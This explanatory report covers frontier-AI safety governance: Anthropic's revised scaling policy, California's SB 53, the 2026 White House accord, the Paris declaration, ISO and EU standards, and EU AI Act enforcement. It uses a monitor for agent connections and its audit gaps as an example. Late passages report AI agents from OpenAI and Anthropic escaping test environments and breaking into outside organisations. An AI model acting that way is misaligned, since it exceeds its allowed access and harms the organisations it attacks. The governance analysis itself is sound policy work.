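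The change in starting point may matter more than the removal of the word "pause". Under the old policy, Anthropic would begin with strong safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new one, it begins with weaker safeguards and will add the most burdensome ones only if competitors do too or if it has a clear lead. If two labs both follow the old rule, both begin with strong safeguards and neither gives the other a reason to relax them. If both follow the new rule, each waits for the other to go first. In a Stag Hunt, both would then end up rushing, even though each would prefer that both be careful.

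Anthropic has reduced this problem by promising to try to match a competitor's better safeguards if it can do so at a similar cost. That helps with cheap improvements but not with the expensive ones, which Anthropic says no company can afford alone. Williams and Freund conclude that if competition is really the obstacle, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation that binds everyone. Amodei's call in September 2026 for the whole industry to slow down is at least consistent with that advice.

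The new policy is also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds. The Seoul text lets a company change its approach if it gives its reasons, and Anthropic gave them at length. But if an explanation is enough to release a company from the central promise, other signatories can abandon that promise in the same way.

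### When publication became a legal duty

California has turned part of the Seoul promise into law. Under Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes, a large frontier developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for its most advanced models. The framework must describe, among other things, how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds at which a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's code of practice contains similar provisions.

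Anthropic counts these laws among the successes of its original policy, and Williams and Freund agree that the voluntary frameworks laid the groundwork for them. This groundwork may be the most lasting effect of the early pledges. Legislators could require a kind of document that already existed, and companies that had voluntarily written one could hardly claim that writing one was impossible.

The biggest change is that California's law requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, whereas the Seoul frameworks were only promises. This duty applies whether or not a developer signed at Seoul, and a developer cannot escape it by withdrawing from a voluntary scheme. In the earlier arithmetic, F now includes legal consequences as well as embarrassment. The chance of detection, q, improves less, because much of what a framework covers happens inside the company.

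California's Senate Bill 53 lets developers write their own frameworks, including the thresholds. Anthropic dropped its pledge after the law had passed, so a duty to publish a framework does not prevent a company from lowering its ambitions. Anthropic also covers its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. A promise made only in the voluntary policy may therefore be no easier to enforce than it was before the law.

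Legally requiring companies to follow their published frameworks could lead them to promise less. If a court may one day read a framework, the company's lawyers have good reason to remove any commitment the company is not certain it can keep. Legislators could prevent this by setting minimum thresholds and safeguards themselves, but they would then have to decide what evidence shows that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic was unable to settle that question for its own models after more than two years of trying.

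## The White House accord of September 2026

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed a one-page accord on AI safety at the White House. The companies promised to monitor their models, work with outside auditors and have board members make sure problems get fixed. The accord is not legally binding and initially had no deadlines. On 3 December, the White House announced dates for most of the steps, the earliest at the end of that month.

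### What the companies signed

NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) gives the full title as "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". "Super intelligence" here means AI, so the accord covers the models that companies are training and selling now. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, Trump ordered federal agencies on the same day to use the new term wherever the law allows.

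Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI (now part of SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which made promises to the White House in 2023, did not sign.

The text is only 308 words long, according to the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promised "robust internal controls" to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The controls should also stop models from hacking or accessing technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team and an independent external auditor or evaluator each check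 that the controls work and report to an independent committee of the company's board, which must ensure that the company fixes any problems.

Suppose a lab has a program that is meant to alert staff whenever an AI agent connects to a computer outside its test environment. The internal team would check that the alerts arrive and that somebody acts on them. The auditor might make 100 unauthorised connections and count the alerts. If only 80 arrived, the auditor would tell the board committee, which would have the lab repair the program.

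However, the auditor only has to assess whether the controls are "operating as intended", which depends on what the company intended. If the company designed its program to check 5% of connections and it does so, an auditor could truthfully report that it works as intended, even though it would miss about 95% of unauthorised connections. The word "robust" suggests a higher standard, but the Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026) asks which agency or document would determine whether a company's controls meet it.

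Unlike the Seoul commitments, the accord contains no promise to hold back a dangerous model, even while a company fixes a problem.

The six companies agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices, and they accepted that it might eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The accord contains no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", while House Speaker Mike Johnson described it as a statement of principles and voluntary commitments.

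### The December timetable

Officials from Trump's AI task force met representatives of all six companies on 3 December. The table shows the resulting dates. They come from the parts of the White House statement quoted by CNA and, for the technical controls, by the Russian state outlet Sputnik in *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026).

| Step | Date | Wording |
|---|---|---|
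| Form an internal team | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" (CNA's word) |
| Hire an external auditor | 31 December 2026 | "agreed" (CNA's word) |
| Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | 31 December 2026 | "agreed to announce" |
| Have minimum internal standards for controls | 31 January 2027 | "committed" |
| Have an independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | "will aim to" |

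The companies had already promised in September to designate such a committee, so the softer wording applies only to the date of its review. A company whose committee has not met by 31 January can still say that it tried to meet that date. The firmest wording, "committed", applies to the minimum standards, but the quoted statement does not specify what they must contain. It is also unclear whether the six companies will share the same minimum standards or each write their own.

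The companies have no deadline for introducing the technical controls. By 31 December they only have to announce how and when they will do so. The other steps also come in an awkward order, because each company should hire its auditor a month before its minimum standards are due, and its board committee may hold its first review on the day they are due. That review could establish little more than whether the team, the auditor and the standards exist. The auditor could still usefully spend January criticising the draft standards.

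The latest company-by-company account of what the signatories were doing is an Associated Press report carried by the Los Angeles Times in mid-October. OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors. Anthropic was bringing in independent evaluators and discussing collaborations with industry groups. Meta pointed to its updated standards for training, evaluating and releasing models, and to work on the governance of its board. Google referred to a post in which Pichai said the company did appropriate testing. Nvidia and Musk's company did not respond.

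OpenAI's agreement in November to open its unreleased models to four independent organisations may count towards the auditor promise. But an auditor under the accord would have to audit the controls around a model, which is different from testing the model itself. No signatory is known to have publicly confirmed completing all the steps due in December.

### What would let outsiders check

The roadmap is the only item that the companies explicitly agreed to announce. Outsiders would need more information from each company to confirm the other items.

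A company would have to name the internal team's leader and publish the team's size, its duties and whom it reports to. It would also have to state whether the team can stop a training run. Most of these companies already had safety staff and could meet the deadline by renaming a department, so readers would need to know what the team can do that those staff could not.

To confirm the auditor's appointment, the company would need to publish the auditor's name, the contract date and a description of the work. To show that the audit was serious, it would also need to disclose which models and records the auditor could examine, which controls the auditor tested, how often they failed and which failures had not yet been repaired. The company could leave out details that would help an attacker. In the alert program example, it could report 80 alerts in 100 attempts without explaining how the other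 20 connections went undetected.

A useful roadmap would set a date and a measurable target for each control, such as "monitor at least 95% of agent sessions by 31 March", because no one can tell whether a company has missed a goal as vague as "strengthen monitoring". The company would then have to report the actual percentage in April.

To check each company's minimum standards, outsiders would need to read the text, including figures such as how quickly staff must respond to an alert. Comparing the six texts would show whether the companies had agreed on a common minimum. To let outsiders check the board committee, a company would have to publish the members' names, their financial ties to the company and the date of the meeting. If the company also listed the problems the committee found and later reported which ones it had fixed, outsiders could see whether the review had any effect.

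### Who chooses and pays the auditor

NDTV Profit notes that the accord does not specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they should apply. The Cato Institute interprets it as letting each lab choose its own auditor, who would not need a government licence. The December timetable supports this reading because it has each company hire an auditor. Each company would presumably also pay its auditor, since there is no known arrangement for anyone else to pay.

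Graham Steele, a former assistant secretary at the US Treasury, told the Associated Press that this structure can expose both internal teams and outside evaluators to undue pressure. An auditor that criticises a client may lose the contract, and with only six signatories there are few potential replacements. If an auditor finds half of the serious failures in a lab's controls but reports only 60% of those it finds, the chance of detection, q, is 30%. In the Prisoner's Dilemma at the start, the penalty would then have to exceed 3.3 to make care the better choice, compared with 2 if the auditor reported everything it found. Since the auditor reports to the board and not to the public, the actual penalty may be only an instruction to fix the problem.

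Companies listed on US stock exchanges also pay their own financial auditors. But independent directors must choose the auditor, and a public oversight body inspects the audit firms. The accord's board committees could choose the auditors too. The timetable makes that difficult this time, because a committee that first meets in January cannot have chosen an auditor that the company hired in December.

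### The case for the accord

The companies signed the accord 17 days after Amodei published his call to slow down, whereas the members of the Frontier Model Forum took 20 months to agree on sharing information. The accord also includes more companies than the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Musk's company is the most important addition because it does not belong to the Forum either. The Western Journal quotes a post in which Zuckerberg welcomed these commitments from the leaders of "every major American lab", although that description leaves out Microsoft and Amazon.

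Presidential backing could give a voluntary promise more weight, because a company that ignores it risks annoying a government that buys its products and can restrict its exports. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise". He later appointed two senior officials, Jay Clayton and Andrew Ferguson, to a "Super Intelligence Force". But he said the force's purpose was to keep the United States dominant in AI, and in October the White House did not directly answer questions about how it would monitor the companies.

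The Cato Institute, a think tank that generally favours limited government, argues that flexible controls can change as models improve, while detailed regulations may go out of date. It says auditors may find flaws before anyone is harmed, and their reports could later help a court distinguish recklessness from an accident. Cato also suggests that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that break their public promises.

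This last possibility would give the accord some of the enforcement that its text lacks. The FTC could easily show that a company had falsely claimed to have hired an auditor, but it would find it much harder to prove that the company's controls were not "robust". Ferguson, the FTC chairman who would have to bring such a case, also sits on Trump's new force. The agency has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies, but it concerns dangers to consumers and is not known to involve compliance with the accord.

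### Objections to the accord

David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" and gave the companies a lot of freedom. He added that the time between model generations was now "measured in weeks". The timetable's last date is almost 18 weeks after the signing, so a lab could release several models before its minimum standards are due. A law might take longer to pass, and the accord does not prevent one. Robinson's objection is more serious if politicians treat the accord as a reason not to legislate. On the day of the signing, Trump promised never to "stifle" the technology and rejected calls for guardrails.

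Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society argues that reducing the risks requires legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between labs. The accord does little to change that race, because a lab that stops to repair a model can still lose customers to one that does not.

Sarah Myers West, a former FTC adviser who co-directs the research nonprofit AI Now, objects that the new accord lacks the specific guidelines for tests and public reports that the 2023 commitments contained. That is a real loss for outsiders, but the accord defines jobs for an auditor and a board committee, and it now has dates.

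It is also uncertain how much the accord changed. Rugaber and colleagues note that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had previously promised to. Before the signing, for example, Amodei had proposed putting outside evaluators inside labs. The accord's effect would be clearest if Meta, Nvidia or Musk's company accepted an auditor that it would otherwise have refused. None of the three had announced an auditor in response to an Associated Press inquiry in October.

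The Cato Institute supports the accord but also worries that it sets no limits on what the government may do to a company that falls short, or even to one that passes its audit. Officials could use export controls or other measures with little justification. This could frighten companies without making them safer. A penalty encourages care only if a careless lab is more likely to receive it than a careful one. If both face a 20% chance of government action, being careful does not reduce a lab's risk of being penalized.

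Cato also points out that a new lab that hasn't signed the accord could ignore it. Courts might treat the four layers as normal practice for the whole industry, but that would take time, and smaller companies would then have to follow rules they had no part in writing.

### The Paris declaration and the Dumfries House Principles

On 9 November, nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration at a remote meeting convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists the governments as Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia. Of these, only Anthropic and OpenAI also signed the White House accord. Developers promised to disclose their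 models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, to support independent evaluation where appropriate, and to build ways of shutting models down, including during training and internal use. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository, which would give outsiders more to check than the accord does. The declaration calls for independent evaluation and compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but it sets no deadlines and names no evaluator or standard. Libnanews (2026) reports that the French presidency's announcement included no timetable or sanctions.

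The Dumfries House Principles, which King Charles III launched at Buckingham Palace on 4 December, are less demanding. According to The National, executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon attended, but attending did not necessarily mean signing anything. The principles grew out of a meeting the King hosted at Dumfries House in Scotland in September, and Demis Hassabis is their best-known backer in the industry. One principle is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". This could matter a great deal in a dispute over who should pay for damage caused by an AI agent, but it does not settle how to divide the cost. The National mentions no deadline or outside check, and reports that the principles are not meant to shape future regulation.

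## Formal standards and the EU code of practice

The Paris declaration calls for compliance with standards that national authorities set or recognise, but few such standards apply to frontier models yet. An international standard typically takes about three years, because experts from many countries have to agree on a text before their national bodies vote on it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI took only about a year to write, and most leading labs have signed it. Since August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has had the power to enforce the law behind the code.

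### How ISO makes a standard

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is a network of national standards bodies, one per country, and companies have no vote in it. A lab that wants to influence a standard has to get its experts onto a national committee, where they work alongside people from universities, government and other companies.

A standard starts as a proposal, which members can approve, reject or return for a clearer definition, according to ISO's list of stages. A working group of experts then writes the text. The group can circulate successive drafts until its experts are satisfied, according to course material from Standards Norway. The parent committee may then collect comments on a committee draft, or skip that stage and go straight to the enquiry stage.

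At the enquiry stage, ISO sends the draft to all its members for 12 weeks, and each national body gathers comments in its own country. Countries that participate in the committee must vote, and other full members may. The draft passes if two-thirds of the participating countries support it and no more than a quarter of all votes cast are negative.

Suppose 30 participating countries vote, with 21 in favour and 9 against. The 70% support is enough, but the draft fails because 30% of the votes are negative. If ten countries that did not help write the draft also vote in favour, the negative share falls to 9 out of 40, or 22.5%, and the draft passes. A close vote can therefore depend on countries that know little about the subject.

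If the comments lead to technical changes, members vote again on a final draft. *ISO Standards lifecycle*, a guide by the consultancy Critical Catalyst, gives eight weeks for this vote. The two ballots together take 20 weeks, and writing the standard usually takes much longer.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

The best-known AI standard is ISO/IEC 42001, which ISO developed with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It covers an organisation's "management system" for AI, meaning the policies, roles and procedures it uses to control how it develops or uses AI. The version of ISO's *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (2023) that went to the final vote is dated 22 September 2023, and the finished standard came out on 18 December. It is 51 pages long, according to IEC (2023). ISO (2023) sells it for 225 Swiss francs, so outsiders have to pay to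 read the rules that a certified company claims to follow.

An organisation that adopts the standard must decide which of its activities the system covers, find out what affected people need and expect, and make its leaders responsible for the system. It must also assess the risks of its AI, audit itself, correct any faults and keep improving. The standard applies to organisations of any size that provide or use AI, from a hospital with a scheduling program to a lab that trains frontier models.

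A company that wants certification to an ISO standard hires a separate certification body, because ISO does not certify companies itself. The body's auditors read the company's procedures, then interview staff and examine records to see whether the company follows them. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a smaller audit each year. The company pays the auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as under the White House accord.

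Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had been certified under ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for AI management systems. Amazon's cloud business had announced its own certification two months earlier, but only for four of its AI services. The standard lets each organisation choose what its management system covers. Customers therefore need to check the scope of a certificate, because certification of a cloud service is not evidence of how the same company trains its models.

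Even a certificate that covers a whole lab is weak evidence that any particular model is safe. Suppose labs A and B both require a biological safety test and a senior manager's signature before each release. Lab A has virologists spend six weeks trying to get dangerous instructions out of its model. Lab B asks its model 20 textbook questions. An auditor who checks only that each lab ran its test and got the signature could pass both, although lab B has learned almost nothing about how dangerous its model is.

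The certificate still has some value. A lab that has to name the person who approves a release is less likely to skip the decision by accident, and its records can help investigators later. In the earlier arithmetic, certification raises q, the chance of detection, for a lab with no safety process, but raises it much less for a lab with a well-documented process and poor tests.

### Standards take years, and the best model changes every few weeks

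Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into an index of how capable AI models are. By its count, the lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and the median leader held it for about seven weeks. An international standard typically takes three years to develop, about 22 times as long. Even the last stage of work on ISO/IEC 42001, from the date on the final draft to publication, took 12 weeks, also longer than the median lead.

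This comparison makes standards look worse than they are, because a standard does not become outdated just because a new model takes the lead. A rule requiring labs to report how many attempts they give a model at each hacking task would have been as useful for the models of 2024 as for those of 2026. It would also prevent the misleading comparisons described earlier. A standard that prescribed particular test questions would become outdated much faster, because by the time it was published, every leading model might answer them all correctly or have seen them in training.

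Formal standards therefore suit the parts of safety work that change slowly, such as record-keeping, the division of responsibilities and the format of incident reports. Safety tests belong in documents that experts can revise within weeks.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) can work faster than ISO because it writes its own guidance and does not need an international vote. It asked for comments on a planned AI Risk Management Framework in July 2021 and published the framework 18 months later, in January 2023. Under the framework, an organisation assigns responsibility (govern), identifies where its AI could cause harm (map), estimates how serious the harm could be (measure) and acts on the result (manage). The framework is voluntary, and NIST does not certify organisations that follow it. In July 2024, NIST added a version for generative AI.

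NIST works on frontier models mainly through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The centre tests models and writes guidance. In January 2025 it issued a second draft of advice on preventing the misuse of highly capable models, with steps that run from predicting misuse before training to watching for it after release. Guidance like this could define the "robust" controls that the White House accord requires, but only if companies agreed to use it or a law required them to.

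### Europe's missed deadlines

European law can give a standard much more force. The European Commission asks a recognised standards organisation to write the standard, reviews the result and publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard carries the presumption of compliance described at the start only after that reference is published. The Commission can refuse to publish the reference, but it cannot rewrite the technical content.

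CEN and CENELEC do this work for AI through their joint committee, JTC 21. The table shows how long the first harmonised standard took.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2021 | CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 |
| 22 May 2023 | The Commission requests standards for the planned AI Act |
| 30 April 2025 | The original deadline passes |
| October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC adopt emergency measures and aim for the last quarter of 2026 |
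| 12 July 2026 | They adopt EN 18286, on quality management |
| 19 October 2026 | The Commission announces the reference in the Official Journal |

Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act* gives the adoption date, and Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, a Spanish report, covers the October announcement. CEN and CENELEC finished this standard more than 14 months after the original deadline. Almost 41 months passed between the request and the announcement that gave the standard legal effect. At the rate Epoch AI counted, the lead would pass from one AI model to another about 24 times in that period.

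Adam Leon Smith, a specialist in AI standards, blames the delay on the complexity of the task, limited resources and the need to reach agreement in an unusually large and varied committee. The AI Act also contains requirements that no existing international standard covered, so the committee could not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001 and similar texts.

In the emergency measures, CEN and CENELEC were willing to give up parts of their usual review process for speed. *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a small group of experts would finish six of the most delayed drafts before the usual working groups saw them for final comments. If a draft did well at the public enquiry, it could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the comments in the next version. For example, if a hospital association pointed out during the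 enquiry that a rule would not work for medical devices, the standard could still come into use with the fault and be corrected later. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the shortcuts could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

By December 2026, only a small part of the work had legal effect. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that EN 18286 gives a presumption of conformity with Article 17 of the AI Act, which covers quality management. A fact sheet from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official site on quality and standards, lists 18 documents that JTC 21 has published and 35 still in development. The 35 include the drafts on risk management and trustworthiness, which bear more directly on whether a system is safe. Several of the published documents are technical reports, and one sets out the skills an AI ethicist needs.

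These standards would do little to control frontier models even if they were all finished. The Commission's request covers "high-risk" AI systems, such as those companies use to select job applicants or police use to identify people. A lab that trains a general-purpose model has separate duties under other articles of the Act. It would need the harmonised standards mainly if it also sold a high-risk system.

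### Why Europe postponed the high-risk duties

In July 2026, the EU delayed most of its rules for high-risk AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments that took effect on 27 July, moved the duties for listed uses such as hiring and policing from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It moved the duties for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

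According to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*, a law firm's summary, one official reason the Omnibus postponed the rules was to allow time to put the necessary harmonised standards and "support measures" in place. This is plausible, since companies would otherwise have had to meet detailed legal duties without the documents meant to explain how.

The delay also gave some companies what they had wanted for other reasons. In July 2025, Verdict's *EU introduces code of practice for general-purpose AI* reported that the chief executives of companies such as Airbus and BNP Paribas had urged the EU to pause its rules, arguing that unclear regulation threatened Europe's competitiveness. The Omnibus also aimed to simplify the law and reduce overlaps. Late standards gave supporters of a delay a strong practical argument, but no one can know whether the EU would have kept the original dates if the standards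 had been ready.

This is a serious weakness in using harmonised standards to enforce safety. When a legal duty depends on a technical standard, delays in writing the standard can delay the duty, and companies that dislike the duty may help write the standard. There is no evidence that any company deliberately slowed JTC 21, but the incentive to do so exists. Legislators could reduce it by fixing a date on which the duty applies whether or not the standard is ready.

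### How experts wrote the code of practice

The separate rules for general-purpose models began to apply on schedule, on 2 August 2025. No harmonised standard covered them, so providers can rely on a code of practice until European standards come into effect (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *An Introduction to the Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*).

Thirteen independent experts wrote the code, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). They consulted AI developers, academics, civil society groups and companies that build products on other firms' models. Kelly (2025) reports in *The EU Commission Publishes General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice* that drafting took nearly a year and involved thousands of participants. The code came out on 10 July 2025, about two months late. Even so, it took less than a third of the time that EN 18286 took to go from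 request to legal effect.

The code was written faster partly because the experts could listen to objections and then settle on a wording, while a standards committee has to negotiate until few members still object. The experts could also draw on the safety policies that labs had published after the Seoul summit. The Commission and a board of representatives from national governments then confirmed that the code was an adequate way to show compliance.

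A smaller group of drafters also gives outsiders more reason to worry about hidden influence. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports a complaint that consultancies the Commission hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest. One of the groups behind the complaint was Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying.

### What the safety chapter requires

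The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for every provider of a general-purpose model. The third is for the few providers whose models are advanced enough to pose "systemic risk", which means the risk of large-scale harm such as a chemical attack, a major cyberattack or the loss of human control over an AI.

Under the safety chapter, a provider writes a framework for managing these risks, decides in advance what level of risk it will accept, tests its model against that level, and protects the model from theft. Before selling the model in Europe, the provider sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, a report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable. It must usually bring in independent evaluators. It must also report serious incidents within deadlines that range from two days for a severe disruption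 of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health.

The chapter also covers who in the company is responsible for risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes four roles that a provider has to assign: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. For example, the head of a model team might own the risk, a central safety team might monitor it, internal auditors might check the work of both, and a board committee might oversee them all. The provider must give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. If a safety team could not get computing time for its tests, that would suggest the company was not following the code.

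The White House accord divides the work similarly, but the auditor reports only to the company's board, while a signatory of the code has to explain itself to a regulator.

Under the code, each lab still chooses the level of risk it will accept, as in the Seoul commitments, so two labs could reach different decisions about equally dangerous models. But the AI Office receives both labs' reasoning and can question the one with the weaker case.

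### Who signed

The table takes its list of signatories from the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* and Meta's refusal to sign from *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025).

| Position | Companies |
|---|---|
| Signed the whole code | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and 13 others |
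| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Declined to sign | Meta |
| Not on the list | DeepSeek, Alibaba and other leading Chinese developers |

Five of the Frontier Model Forum's six members signed, and so did xAI, which is not a member. xAI supported the part that promotes safety but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Google also had reservations about the AI Act when it signed. Mistral also signed, but in December 2025 it still had not published the safety policy it had promised at Seoul. The code requires it to write one and give it to the AI Office, although the public may see only a summary.

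Bertuzzi wrote that observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that companies that do not sign have the same legal duties and must prove by other means that they meet them. Meta, which declined to sign, therefore still has to comply but gave up the easiest way of showing that it does.

The code's main advantage over the pledges described earlier is that it is backed by the AI Act, which applies to every provider that sells an advanced model in Europe. A rival could refuse to make the pledges, but it can avoid the Act's duties only by staying out of the European market and losing the revenue.

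The signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. It brings competing labs together, as the private talks between OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind do, but with published rules of procedure, a public list of members and an official present. The taskforce is probably a worse place to admit an embarrassing failure, since the chair works for the regulator, but it should be a good place to settle how to interpret an unclear requirement.

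### What changed on 2 August 2026

For the first year of the general-purpose AI rules, providers had legal duties but the Commission could not punish violations. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now demand technical documents, test models itself, order corrective steps and issue fines. Enforcement starts a year later for models already on sale before August 2025.

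The AI Office also gained 38 staff and a confidential channel for employees to report possible violations, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. The channel may prove as valuable as the power to demand documents, because a regulator cannot request documents it does not know exist, and employees are often the only people outside a lab's management who know that it skipped a test.

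The European Commission sent the first formal requests for information on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Some concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. The Commission did not name the recipients of these, which reportedly included some of the most advanced developers. Other requests went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office.

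In October, the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents had broken into outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, adds that the AI Office had first looked at documents the companies provided voluntarily and found them insufficient. Under a purely voluntary scheme, the matter could have ended there. It is unclear whether these requests were separate from the August ones. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* dates the Commission's approach to the two companies to October, but Virkkunen listed almost the same subjects as those in the August requests.

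Bloomberg reported in early December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

The companies may be able to argue that the AI Act does not apply. Some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market, and the agents in question were being tested. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* interpreted the Act more broadly, saying that it does not apply during testing but does once a model escapes from the test environment and affects the EU market. If the courts disagree, the code's safety chapter could have no legal force behind it during testing, when some of the most dangerous failures happen.

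The size of the fine also limits how much enforcement can deter labs. Bloomberg gives the maximum as 3% of a company's yearly sales, or about 11 days' sales. If a careless lab has a 25% chance of being caught and paying the maximum, its expected fine is less than three days' sales. A lab that expected to earn more than that by rushing a release could still choose to do so. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale in Europe or order its withdrawal, which for a successful product would usually cost the lab much more than the fine.

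### What labs have done differently

The best evidence of an effect on the labs' conduct comes from the summer of 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Commission about their agents' attacks before telling the public, according to officials quoted in The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both companies had signed a code that requires them to report serious incidents, and the officials spoke two days before enforcement began.

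Financial Express, however, describes these briefings as voluntary, and companies often warn regulators about bad news that is about to become public. The code and the coming enforcement powers probably made the warnings more likely, but they do not fully explain the companies' disclosures, since Anthropic and OpenAI also published accounts of the incidents in a form the code did not require.

More than a year after the duty to publish training-data summaries began to apply, over 30 providers had neither published one nor talked to the AI Office about it. The formal requests gave them a deadline and a risk of fines for misleading answers. If many of these companies now publish summaries, the change will be fairly easy to attribute to enforcement, because the legal duty and the informal talks had not led them to do so.

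There is less evidence of effects on frontier safety itself. No lab has publicly attributed a delayed release or a repaired model to the code, to ISO/IEC 42001 or to a European standard. The labs' reports to the AI Office are mostly confidential, so the code may have led to changes that outsiders cannot see. Labs were also under other pressure to make such changes. When OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside organisations examine its unreleased models, it was subject to both the code and the White House accord, so the agreement cannot be attributed to either one alone.

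### How open the procedure really is

Supporters of formal standards point to the open procedures and wide membership of the bodies that write them. ISO's members include China's national standards body, so Chinese experts can help write its AI standards even though their companies are not part of the Frontier Model Forum or the labs' private talks. CEN-CENELEC says JTC 21 has had the widest participation of any European work on AI standards, with small businesses, academics and campaign groups taking part.

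Participation is wide but weighted towards industry. Of the 143 people on JTC 21, 55% represented companies (54 people) or consultancies (24), according to a Corporate Europe Observatory count reported in *Big tech too influential over AI standards, warns report* (Kroet, 2025). Almost a quarter of the company representatives worked for American firms. Corporate Europe Observatory argues in *Bias baked in* (2025) that companies including Microsoft, Amazon, IBM, Google and Huawei are producing permissive standards that could seriously weaken the AI Act, and that independent experts lack the numbers and money to resist them.

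The campaign group opposes corporate influence in general, and its count does not show that companies outvoted anyone. Companies also employ many of the people who understand the technology. But outsiders cannot easily check the charge because they cannot see who argued for what. When the campaigners asked for the experts' affiliations and the minutes of one working group, the Commission replied that it did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing the affiliations.

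The group then complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU institutions. In its reply, the Commission described standard-setting as a private, market-driven activity and pointed to its own safeguards. Seven of its officials observe JTC 21's work without a vote, and CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on who takes part. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts, and the Commission can still reject a finished standard that does not meet the law's requirements.

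These safeguards help the Commission more than the public. After receiving the Commission's answers, the European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote to its president that important questions about transparency remained, in a letter her office published. On 27 November 2026 she asked the Commission to make sure that the standards were developed more transparently, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

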